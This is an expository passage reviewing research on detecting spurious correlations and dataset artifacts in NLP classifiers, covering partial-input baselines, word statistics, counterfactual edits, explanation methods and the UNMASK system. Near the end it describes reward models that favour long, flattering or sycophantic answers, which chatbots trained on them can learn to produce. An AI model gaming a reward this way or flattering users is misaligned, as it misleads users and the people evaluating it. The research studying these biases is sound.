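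| Dataset | Origin of the examples | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote the hypotheses | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI | People wrote the hypotheses | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SciTail | People only labelled the pairs | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| JOCI | People only labelled the pairs | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SICK | People only labelled the pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| ADD-1 | People only labelled the pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
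| MPE | People only labelled the pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | Converted from another task | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| DPR | Converted from another task | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The gain over guessing is largest for SNLI, where crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. SPR comes second, although nobody wrote its hypotheses by hand. It includes statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows what the words mean can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, because a model that uses such knowledge isn't strictly wrong, though it isn't doing inference. In FN+, the classifier could use grammar as a clue. A program had made the hypotheses by swapping a word of the premise for a possible synonym, and bad swaps produced ungrammatical sentences like "That is the road the system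 works". Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed.

A film review has no premise to remove, so in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) deleted everything except stop words, which are very common words such as "and", "of" and "the". They shuffled the stop words and trained BERT on them. Each dataset they used has two equally common labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

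| Dataset | Task | Full text (%) | Shuffled stop words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Sentiment of business reviews | 97.6 | 77.3 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 94.2 | 68.7 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 66.9 | 63.1 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentiment of film reviews | 85.2 | 60.5 |
| SST | Sentiment of film reviews | 92.4 | 60.3 |
| Twitter | Positive or negative emotion | 98.4 | 57.8 |

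Liusie and colleagues go too far when they argue that a shuffled list of stop words should have no causal relation to the label, so any accuracy above 50% must come from spurious correlations. Their stop-word list, from the language toolkit NLTK, includes "not", "no" and "very", which do affect a sentence's sentiment. The number of stop words also indicates roughly how long the review was. The most worrying result is for BoolQ, where BERT did only 3.8 points better with the whole question and passage than with the stop words.

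A partial-input test can also leave out words altogether. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) examined datasets for telling AI-written text from human writing. A logistic regression that used only 27 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation frequency, had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the labels) between 0.833 and 0.997. Four of the features describe formatting, such as the frequency of line breaks and curly quotation marks, and can simply reflect how the files were processed. When the researchers made these four uninformative, the score fell by 0.20 to 0.27. They count formatting clues as spurious but accept differences in style as legitimate evidence. Sentence length could therefore be a shortcut in NLI but legitimate evidence in detecting AI-written text.

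### What high and low scores show

A high partial-input score shows that the remaining text contains information about the label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that the score doesn't show whether a model given the full input uses that information. Gururangan and colleagues tried to test this by dividing the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI models given the full input scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. This is plausible, but the hard examples may be harder for other reasons too, and a model that used only the hypothesis would not get 72.7% of them right.

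Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a clearer case in which the same cue affected some models and not others. They studied a benchmark in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's failed task and names the step where the agent went wrong. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately found the faulty step in all 311 logs from one agent system and in 95% of 3,276 logs from another, even though finding the error should require comparing that step with others. In the first system, the classifier's largest weights were on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". GPT-4.1, which could read the whole log, found only 58.8% of the errors in the same system.

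The logs from that system have another cue. In 310 of the 311, the agent's written reasoning stops after the faulty step because of how the benchmark's builders inserted the errors. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, judges they had fine-tuned on such logs lost 31 to 99 points of accuracy, while judges without this training lost at most 9. The fine-tuned judges had scored between 99.7% and 100% on the original logs, so the benchmark alone would have made them look best.

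A dataset can contain artifacts despite a low partial-input score, because a clue may be visible only when both parts of the input are present. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this by adding one code letter to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis.

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
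|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every letter occurs once with each label, so neither letter alone predicts the label. A classifier that uses both letters can predict every label correctly without understanding either sentence. Counting single words would miss this cue, as it would in the XOR example.

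Feng and colleagues also looked for a real clue of this kind in SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also got the last noun of the premise, which amounts to solving 15% of the examples it had got wrong. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the premise noun "camera", it correctly answered "contradiction". In similar training examples, children smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person, though guessing that a child in front of a camera is not crying takes some knowledge of the world.

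A hypothesis-only model can also miss artifacts that are absent from its training data. *IndoNLI* reports fewer artifacts in the test examples that experts wrote, but its hypothesis-only models were trained only on hypotheses written by lay people. The paper acknowledges that the experts' examples may contain other artifacts.

Some researchers train a model on complete pairs and remove the premise only when they test it. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet scored between 35% and 36% on MultiNLI under this test, about the same as always guessing the most common label. One older network scored 45%. The paper takes a low score as a sign that a model does not exploit artifacts, but a model trained without empty premises may give the same answer every time. BERT's low score is therefore compatible with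 Ravuru and Srivastava's later finding that it relies on negation words when given complete pairs from the same dataset.

### Balancing thousands of words at once

If skewed words in the training data cause a model's bias, balancing them should reduce it. Serrano and colleagues tested this with many more features than earlier researchers, who had usually balanced a handful. They used an optimization procedure to weight the training examples so that the labels would be equally common for every word that occurred at least 100 times. The table shows the average gap between a word's label shares and an even split. The last two columns show the same average for 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words, which the procedure did not try to balance.

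| Dataset | Words balanced | Gap for words, before | Gap for words, after | Gap for pairs, before | Gap for pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MultiNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 | not reported | not reported |

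The procedure made MultiNLI worse, perhaps because its words were already nearly balanced, so Serrano and colleagues continued with the other three datasets. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the original and reweighted versions. To measure bias, they took the 50 most skewed words for each label and compared the model's accuracy on test examples with a word's usual label to its accuracy on those with a different label. A permutation test then gave the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

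For the models trained on the original SNLI and QQP data, this probability was never above 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. After reweighting, it was never above 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The QNLI models showed only weak evidence of bias before reweighting (0.0057 to 0.053) and none afterwards (0.26 to 0.76). The remaining bias could have come from RoBERTa's pretraining text, so Serrano and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch. Those networks were biased too, and on QQP the evidence of bias was stronger after reweighting, with the probability falling from about 10⁻⁶³⁸ to 10⁻⁷⁶².

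One explanation is that balancing the single words made the pairs less balanced, as the last columns of the table show, and a model may be able to recover a word's old association with a label from the pairs that contain it. This fits Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument that balancing at one level leaves misleading combinations at the next. Another possible cause is lack of variety. If only 13 SNLI examples with "nobody" have an unusual label, giving them more weight doesn't add new examples.

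Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the training data may not be enough to remove bias from a model, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. The average gap for SNLI words fell by only 30%, so some of the models' bias may reflect skews that remained after weighting, although the most skewed words generally improved more than that. Like a z-score, the permutation test doesn't measure how large a difference is or how much it shrank. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the word.

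### Patterns larger than a word

Word lists also miss clues that are phrases or relations between two sentences. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) searches for these by learning a grammar from the dataset.

1. They fit a probabilistic grammar to the texts, without using the labels. For sentence pairs, the grammar generates both sentences together and aligns their words, so that "man/woman" means the second sentence has "woman" where the first has "man".
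2. They find the most probable parse tree for each text.
3. They treat every complete branch of a tree, such as "4/10" or "man/woman", as a feature that is either present or absent, and calculate its mutual information with the label.
4. They group the highest-scoring branches by grammatical category and favoured label, and read through the groups.

Mutual information is the average of PMI over all examples, including those without the feature:

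I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) × log [ P(z, y) / (P(z) × P(y)) ]

The sum runs over every label y and both values of z (present and absent). Because mutual information is an average over all examples, a rare feature gets a low score however strongly it predicts a label. "Nobody" occurs in 2,381 of SNLI's 549,367 training examples and almost always appears in examples labeled contradiction, yet its mutual information with the label is only about 0.007 bits, compared with the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three equally likely labels.

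Among the patterns that Friedman and colleagues found are these:

| Dataset | Pattern | Training examples | Favoured label | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Ratings such as "4/10" and "3/10" | 429 | Negative | 96.8% |
| IMDb | Names such as Steven Seagal and Uwe Boll | 174 | Negative | 95.5% |
| IMDb | Durations such as "30 minutes" | 1,412 | Negative | 76.7% |
| SNLI | Subject replaced, as in man/woman or dog/cat | 1,235 | Contradiction | 91.1% |
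| SNLI | Adjective added, such as "tall" or "sad" | 1,945 | Neutral | 72.1% |
| QQP | Both questions on one popular topic, such as Donald Trump | 2,179 | Same meaning | 82.9% |

The alignment makes the patterns more precise. "A man is walking" entails "A human is walking", but a rule that only required "man" in the premise and "human" in the hypothesis would also match "A man is feeding ducks" and "A man is feeding a human", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second. When Friedman and colleagues dropped the alignment, the features matched more examples but predicted both the labels and BERT's errors less well.

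BERT did better on SNLI examples that followed a pattern than on those that broke it. For replaced verbs, such as standing/sitting, its accuracy was 99.4% on contradictions and 55.6% on the rest, though the second figure probably comes from only about a dozen examples. Friedman and colleagues describe the trend as consistent across all the patterns, but on QQP, BERT did slightly better on pairs that broke the "deleted words" pattern than on those that followed it. The method takes a lot of computation for long sentences, and a length limit excluded about 20% of SNLI and 30% of QQP.

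More recent methods use language models to search for larger patterns. In Ravuru and Srivastava's system, the language model writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, and the system keeps the programs whose high odds ratio persists on held-out data. These programs can express relations such as word overlap without a grammar, but the system can only find patterns that the language model proposes.

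*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids that limit by taking features from inside a neural network. A sparse autoencoder breaks down the network's internal representation of a text into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. The method calculates a normalized form of PMI for pairs of these features and discards pairs with similar descriptions, since a link between related concepts is expected. For comparison, the researchers prompted a language model to list correlations in batches of 1,000 texts, and it found the ones they had planted in only some shuffles of the texts. Even with the autoencoder, a person has to read the top pairs and the matching texts to decide which correlations matter.

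### Why "amazing" and "Spielberg" get the same score

These statistics are all computed from counts, so they can't separate "amazing" from "Spielberg", just as counts couldn't separate "delicious" from "pizza" in Eisenstein's restaurant language. In the invented film-review data, "Spielberg" occurs in 90 positive and 10 negative sentences, which gives it a PMI of 0.85 and a z of 8. "Amazing" would get the same scores from the same counts. Larger features have the same problem: the most informative patterns in IMDb included both opinion adjectives and actors' names, and their mutual information doesn't distinguish the two.

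Partial-input tests have the same problem, because the researcher has to decide beforehand which part of the text should be useless. Liusie and colleagues, for example, counted "not" among the uninformative words. Friedman and colleagues expect someone who knows the task to review the list of patterns and decide which ones a classifier should not use.

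## Testing whether a word affects the label or the model

Once counting has produced a list of suspicious words, researchers still need to find out whether replacing each one would change the true label and whether it would change the model's prediction, since either can change without the other.

| Replacement | True label changes? | Prediction changes? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" with "dull" | Yes | Yes | The model uses legitimate evidence |
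| "Spielberg" with another director | No | Yes | The model uses a shortcut |
| "not" with "now" | Yes | No | The model misses evidence it needs |
| "Spielberg" with another director | No | No | The correlation exists only in the data |

A person can tell whether a word affects the label by reading the altered sentence, but this is slow for hundreds of words in thousands of sentences. The model can label any number of altered texts, but a changed prediction is evidence of a shortcut only if the true label stayed the same, so testing the model also requires a judgement about the label.

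### Matching sentences to isolate a word

Wang and Culotta estimate a word's effect on the label by searching the dataset for pairs of existing sentences in which different words appear in similar contexts.

1. Train a bag-of-words logistic regression and keep the words with large weights. This gave between 270 and 366 words for each of four datasets.
2. Take a sentence s that contains the word w, remove w, and use BERT to turn the five words on either side into a list of numbers.
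3. Find the sentence s\* that does not contain w but has the most similar context around one of its own words.
4. Subtract the label of s\* from the label of s, and average the differences over all N sentences that contain w.
5. Give this average and several other measurements to a second classifier, which predicts whether a person would call the word spurious or genuine.

With labels of +1 for positive and −1 for negative, the average in step 4 is the estimated treatment effect:

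τ(w) = (1/N) × Σ (y(s) − y(s\*))

One pair matches "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. This adds 1 − (−1) = 2 to the sum for "refreshing". Another pair matches "under the direction of spielberg" with "under the direction of kevin". Both sentences are positive, so the pair adds 0 to the sum for "Spielberg".

The estimate depends heavily on the quality of the matches. In the invented review data, "Spielberg" appears in 90 positive and 10 negative sentences, so its average label is 0.8. If every match were the same sentence with another director's name, the labels would agree and τ would be 0. If the matches were no better than random sentences from a balanced dataset, their average label would be 0 and τ would be 0.8, which is just the original correlation. Many matches are loose. One pairs "charting the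 rise of hip-hop culture in general" with "hip-hop has a history, and it's a metaphor", and anything more than five words away from the word being tested can have determined the label.

Wang and Culotta added the second classifier because of this problem. Its inputs include the similarity of the matches, the effect estimated from only the five best matches, and the word's weight in the original model. Two people labelled its training words by judging whether each word should be a determining factor in the label, with 96% agreement. The table shows the classifier's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5. For the last column, Wang and Culotta trained the classifier on words from the other dataset for the same task.

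| Dataset | Spurious words | Genuine words | AUC, same dataset | AUC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

An AUC of 0.66 to 0.82 is useful for deciding which words a person should check first, but too low for deleting words automatically. On the book reviews, the classifier ordered about a third of the pairs wrongly. Its list of likely spurious toxic words included "parasites", which the annotators had called genuine. The transfer results suggest that a developer could label words for one dataset and reuse the classifier on another.

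It is less clear that the classifier measures causation. For film reviews, the average similarity of the matches had a larger weight (1.3) than the treatment effect (0.8). Similarity carries no information about labels, so the classifier may partly be relying on the fact that opinion adjectives occur in more standard phrases than names do.

Wang and Culotta then removed words from the original sentiment models, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They tested the models on a minority group of sentences, in which a spurious word points to the wrong label, and a majority group, in which it points to the right one. AUC on the minority group rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for book reviews, while AUC on the majority group fell by about 20 points for both kinds of review. Overall performance gradually declined because the majority group was larger. Removing the words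 therefore makes sense only if the developer expects the correlations to weaken or reverse in new text.

### Comparing importance across datasets

Another way to separate "Spielberg" from "amazing" is to check whether each word is still important to a model on other data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, start with BERT's attention scores, which measure how much each word contributes to the representation that BERT uses for its prediction. They average each word's score over a dataset, with a penalty for rare words. They then run the same model on a second dataset and look for words that are important only in the first. "Great" should matter in both film and restaurant reviews, but "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews.

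This comparison also flags legitimate words that are specific to one subject, such as "delicious". The researchers therefore replace each remaining word with near-synonyms and drop it from the list if the model's accuracy barely changes. In one kitchen-product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive, so "bread" stayed on the list. The table shows the share of the top 50 words that three crowd workers confirmed as shortcuts after each step.

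| Dataset | Important words | After comparing datasets | After replacing with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp business reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

For film reviews, almost all of the improvement came from the synonyms. The synonym step tests how the model responds to a word, not whether the word affects the label, and it can mistake a genuine word for a shortcut or a shortcut for a genuine word. If the model doesn't know a rare synonym of "delicious", "delicious" will look like a shortcut. If the model has learned to associate both "bread" and "loaf" with complaints, "bread" will look genuine.

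Comparing datasets also requires a reference dataset that lacks the misleading correlation. Ravuru and Srivastava object that one is rarely available when the datasets come from the same annotation procedure, as with SNLI and MultiNLI. Invariant risk minimization, which also looks for stable correlations, has the same weakness.

### From a pattern to a verdict on the model

Ravuru and Srivastava published UNMASK in August 2026. It needs neither a clean reference dataset nor a human-written list of suspects. Their main test used 5,000 MultiNLI examples, balanced across the three labels.

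GPT-4o reads the examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and for each batch proposes up to five patterns that seem unnecessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a one-line Python expression. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o corrects mistakes. On MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

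For each pattern and label, the system counts how many examples have both, only one, or neither. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of an association at least this strong if the pattern and label were unrelated. Since the system runs hundreds of these tests, it applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted patterns. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it, and the result must hold in the 30% of examples set aside to check it. The system then groups patterns that tend to occur together and keeps the ten best. The score gives equal weight to the odds ratio, how often the pattern predicts the right label, and how many of the label's examples contain the pattern.

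To screen a model for reliance on a pattern, the system tests it on examples that contain the pattern but not its usual label. For example, a model that relies on negation should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on these examples than on examples without negation. BERT and RoBERTa both showed this kind of increase in errors for all ten patterns. But the examples may simply be harder, so the system then edits them.

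**Editing the text.** GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern without changing the true label. The code checks that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new text without being told what the answer should be, and if it disagrees with the original label, GPT-4o tries again. For each accepted edit, the system calculates the shift in the model's probability for the label associated with the pattern:

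Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

If removing negation lowers the model's confidence in a contradiction from 80% to 65%, the shift is −15 percentage points. The system counts a model as relying on a pattern if the average shift is below −3 points and a paired t-test gives a probability under 0.01 that chance alone would produce it. The formula printed in the paper uses the edited text in both terms, which would make every shift zero.

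One full run on MultiNLI, including the edits, cost about $9.54 in fees for the language models.

### What the edits revealed about MultiNLI models

The system confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and they were the same patterns in all three training runs of each model. The table shows BERT's average shifts in percentage points.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Shift | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
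|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| Any of 21 negation words in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
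| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | Yes | No |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | Yes | No |
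| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

(The paper's introduction gives the odds ratio of 2.86 for "never" alone, but its tables give it for the whole list of 21 negation words.)

The ten patterns cover about three distinct cues, since three measure word overlap and six involve negative or absolute words. When several patterns occur in one example, GPT-4o usually removes them together. In the edited pair about Nepalese temples, one rewrite removed four patterns, and the shift was attributed to all four. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each pattern's figure is therefore an upper limit on its contribution.

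They use the last row to show that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee reliance, but the evidence is weak. The pattern is rare, and its odds ratio seems to come from about six held-out examples, five of them contradictions. The edits gave only 27 pairs. In one training run, BERT's average shift for this pattern was 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for the list of negation words, which passed the system's test with 421 pairs. An effect of 0.32 would also have passed with about 70 pairs. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence that two models trained on the same data can rely on different patterns. RoBERTa's shifts were smaller than 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT relied on.

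An edit can also lower the model's probability by changing the correct label. In an audit of 50 accepted NLI edits, a human reviewer found that 45 clearly kept the label. The other five were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of all edits changed the label, even a perfect model could show an average shift of nearly −10 points, about as large as the shifts for the contradiction patterns. RoBERTa received the same edited texts, so its predictions should also have shifted if the edits had changed many labels. Label changes are therefore an unlikely explanation for the three patterns that affected only BERT, but this comparison can't rule them out for the patterns that affected both models.

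Harder examples could also explain part of BERT's 15-point drop in the overlap results. To leave no more than two shared words, GPT-4o has to paraphrase most of the sentence. The new version may require knowledge that the original did not, as in Joshi and colleagues' comparison of high- and low-overlap pairs.

### Identity terms and insults

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the system on a version of Civil Comments with labels for mentions of eight identity groups. Without seeing those labels, GPT-4o proposed patterns that covered every group except "male" and "female". By contrast, the ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information were all insults, so they covered none of the groups.

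This is an advantage for a developer who wants a short list of suspects, but a longer list from the word counts might well have included the identity terms too. Insults fill the top places because they are more closely tied to toxicity than group names are. GPT-4o had also been asked for patterns that were irrelevant to the task. Its training text probably included discussions of this well-known bias, so rediscovering it is weaker evidence of the method's value than finding an unknown bias would be.

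The system confirmed all ten of its patterns for both models. For BERT, the probability of "toxic" fell by 43 to 52 points when edits removed the patterns related to identity, and by 67 points when they removed insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are legitimate evidence of toxicity, so the 67-point drop shows that BERT relies on them but does not show that it uses a shortcut. The effect of removing insults also makes the identity figures hard to interpret, because an edit could remove both a group's name and an insult from the same comment. In a stricter version of the test, GPT-4o removed one pattern and left the others in place. For BERT, nine of the ten patterns passed, including all of those about identity, and the pattern for interjections failed.

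Because the patterns are code, they can also sort the training examples into groups for repairing the model. The researchers balanced these groups and retrained only BERT's final layer, which raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Words chosen by mutual information and filtered by the same statistical tests gave 68.2%, and an earlier study reached 70.1% with groups that people labelled by hand. With a different repair method, product of experts, the patterns gave 66.0%, less than the 69.3% from words with high mutual information. On HANS, the best repair raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%.

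### Why no shift need not mean no reliance

The sentiment experiments were meant to check that the system could return a negative result. The system found ten patterns in each of two sets of film reviews, IMDb and SST-2. Nearly all were lists of opinion words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". IMDb had enough data to test eight of its patterns, and SST-2 had enough to test five. The system flagged none of these as patterns BERT relied on. The average shifts were −0.67 points on IMDb and −0.26 points on SST-2.

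Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because a sentiment classifier is supposed to use opinion words. But in an appendix they describe the same words as correlations that "models have learned to ignore". BERT classified 92% of the IMDb reviews correctly, which would be very hard if it ignored words like "superb" and "terrible".

More likely, the edits replaced one opinion word with another. An edit has to remove "superb" and keep the review positive, and the easiest way is to write "outstanding" instead. GPT-4o's instructions ruled out synonyms, but the automatic checks only test whether the listed words are gone and the label is the same, so "outstanding" passes.

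Suppose a logistic regression gives "superb" and "outstanding" a weight of 2 each, and the rest of a short review is neutral. The model predicts a positive label with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%, whichever word the review contains. Replacing "superb" with "outstanding" doesn't change this probability, but deleting "superb" lowers it to 50%. In a long review, even deletion may change little because the other opinion words still favor the same label. IMDb reviews, for example, average 231 words and punctuation marks.

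Another result from the same experiment suggests that BERT does use these words. When the researchers erased the directions associated with the eight IMDb patterns from BERT's internal representation, its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Erasure is crude and probably removed other information about sentiment too, but such a large drop would be surprising if BERT did not use the words.

The edits therefore test only whether a model relies on a word beyond what the word means. A shift of nearly zero for "superb" is then a good sign, because the model treats the word like its synonyms. To test whether the model relies on the word at all, you would have to delete it, or add it to a neutral text, and compare the change in the model's prediction with the change in a person's judgment. The sentiment results also come from only one training run of one model.

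The system is also limited from the start because it can only consider patterns that fit into a line of code. A reviewer's tone, the topic of a comment or a habit of understatement has no simple expression in Python. Some expressions also match more than their descriptions suggest. For IMDb, one pattern is supposed to find "favorite" in a negative context, but it accepts any review that contains both "favorite" and the letters "no", even if those letters are part of a word like "know".

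### Can explanations reveal a planted shortcut?

Word-importance methods score each word in a text for its influence on the prediction. Looking for suspicious words among the top scores seems faster, but different methods can disagree completely. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence in which one method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word to a BERT sentiment classifier and two others ranked it as the least important.

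To find out which methods to trust, the researchers planted shortcuts in two sets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. Some were single made-up words that determined the label. Others were pairs of words that determined it only together or only in a certain order. Models trained on this data correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new examples containing the shortcut, while models trained without it scored 50%, so the researchers knew which words mattered. The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, as a range across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word.

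| Method | How it scores a word | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | Sensitivity of the prediction to small changes in the word's vector | 87–100% | 37–100% |
| Gradient times input | The same sensitivity, multiplied by the vector | 29–59% | 35–100% |
| Integrated gradients | Sensitivity averaged along a path from a blank text | 47–99% | 67–100% |
| LIME | Effect of hiding random sets of words | 59–100% | 66–100% |

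The simplest method was by far the best for BERT but often found only half of the planted words in the LSTM. Integrated gradients also did much worse on BERT with some choices of blank text than with the one in the table. Before using these scores, a developer should plant a similar shortcut in the same kind of model and see which method finds it. But planted shortcuts that always determine the label are probably easier to find than natural ones that are right 70% or 80% of the time.

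Spurious correlations are even harder to detect from a model's explanations if the developer doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this with image classifiers that relied on planted signals, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. They asked 200 people to judge from explanations whether a model was fit for use. None of the explanation methods helped people who had not heard about the possible signals. Some methods also highlighted a signal when the model didn't rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may work even for unknown signals. For text, the safest use of these explanations is to suggest words for an editing test.

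### Large language models as classifiers

Most of these methods were developed for BERT and its relatives. Larger models can still learn shortcuts during fine-tuning, despite their greater knowledge of language. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) used texts labelled with four emotional states and added the word "honestly" to every "excitement" text and no "neutral" ones. BERT classified 91.4% of texts correctly when the test data followed the same pattern, but only 20.3% when the pattern was reversed, which is worse than guessing. They also tested Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models were not reliably more robust.

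A developer can instead prompt a large language model to label a text without fine-tuning it on a skewed dataset. The latest evidence on NLI suggests that these models can use the old cues but don't need them. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), every large language model tested scored 93% to 98% on newly written sentence pairs whose hypotheses contained no such cues. This is a real advance over BERT-era models, which could owe much of their score to those cues.

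The same experiments also gave the models hypotheses without premises. The commercially hosted models and a reasoning model showed no sign of using hypothesis cues on MultiNLI, but they did use them on new examples written in the MultiNLI style, which a test on the original dataset would have missed. The paper concludes that a MultiNLI score can't show whether a model understands the sentences, because a model that uses cues and one that draws inferences can get similar scores. The new pairs can show that a model is able to draw the inference, but not that it does so when an easier cue is available.

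Training by trial and error can also create shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a language model learned to answer questions using a search tool and a Python interpreter. The researchers added a meaningless web-index tag to some of the factual questions in its training data. When they later added the tag to maths problems, which require no searching, the measure of unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 points on grade-school problems and 19.9 points on harder ones. Tags that suggested programming, added to maths questions during training, had almost no effect on the use of Python for factual questions (−0.3 and +0.7 points). The model had improved at the search task during training but hardly at maths, so it may have learned the shortcut only where it was learning the task. This test has the same logic as the one with "honestly", except that the model was choosing tools instead of labels.

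### Reward models and their preferences

Reward models resemble ordinary text classifiers. Developers use them to score a chatbot's possible answers during training, so if a reward model gives higher scores to long or flattering answers, the chatbot can learn to write them. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists seven properties that can sway these scores: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji or exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

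Ravuru and Srivastava looked for such patterns in RewardBench2, a dataset of good and bad answers for testing reward models, and found strong correlations in several categories.

| Category | Pattern in the answer | Favours | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase, after a request involving personal information | Chosen answer | 161 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen answer | 22.7 |
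| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected answer | 6.4 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen answer | 2.8 |

The experiment included no reward model, so the odds ratios describe only the data. The largest ratio may not be spurious, since refusing to reveal personal information can be the correct answer in a safety test. In the Focus category, long answers are unexpectedly more likely to be rejected, so a reward model that favoured length would do badly there and the benchmark could reveal that bias.

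Editing the answers gives more direct evidence about the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts with 50 pairs of answers for each reward model and generates possible reasons for the model's preferences. It keeps a reason as a potential bias only if the model's ranking of the answers differed from people's and if edits in both directions changed the scores as predicted. Requiring disagreement excludes many legitimate reasons, but it also misses any bias that matched people's preferences in those 50 pairs.

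Rewriting an answer can change its score for reasons unrelated to the property being tested, such as smoother grammar. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers and then to rewrite those rewrites. Comparing two texts written by GPT-4o makes it less likely that general effects of its style will be mistaken for effects of length or vagueness. The same precaution would strengthen the tests of BERT and RoBERTa, which compare a crowd worker's sentence with GPT-4o's version of it.

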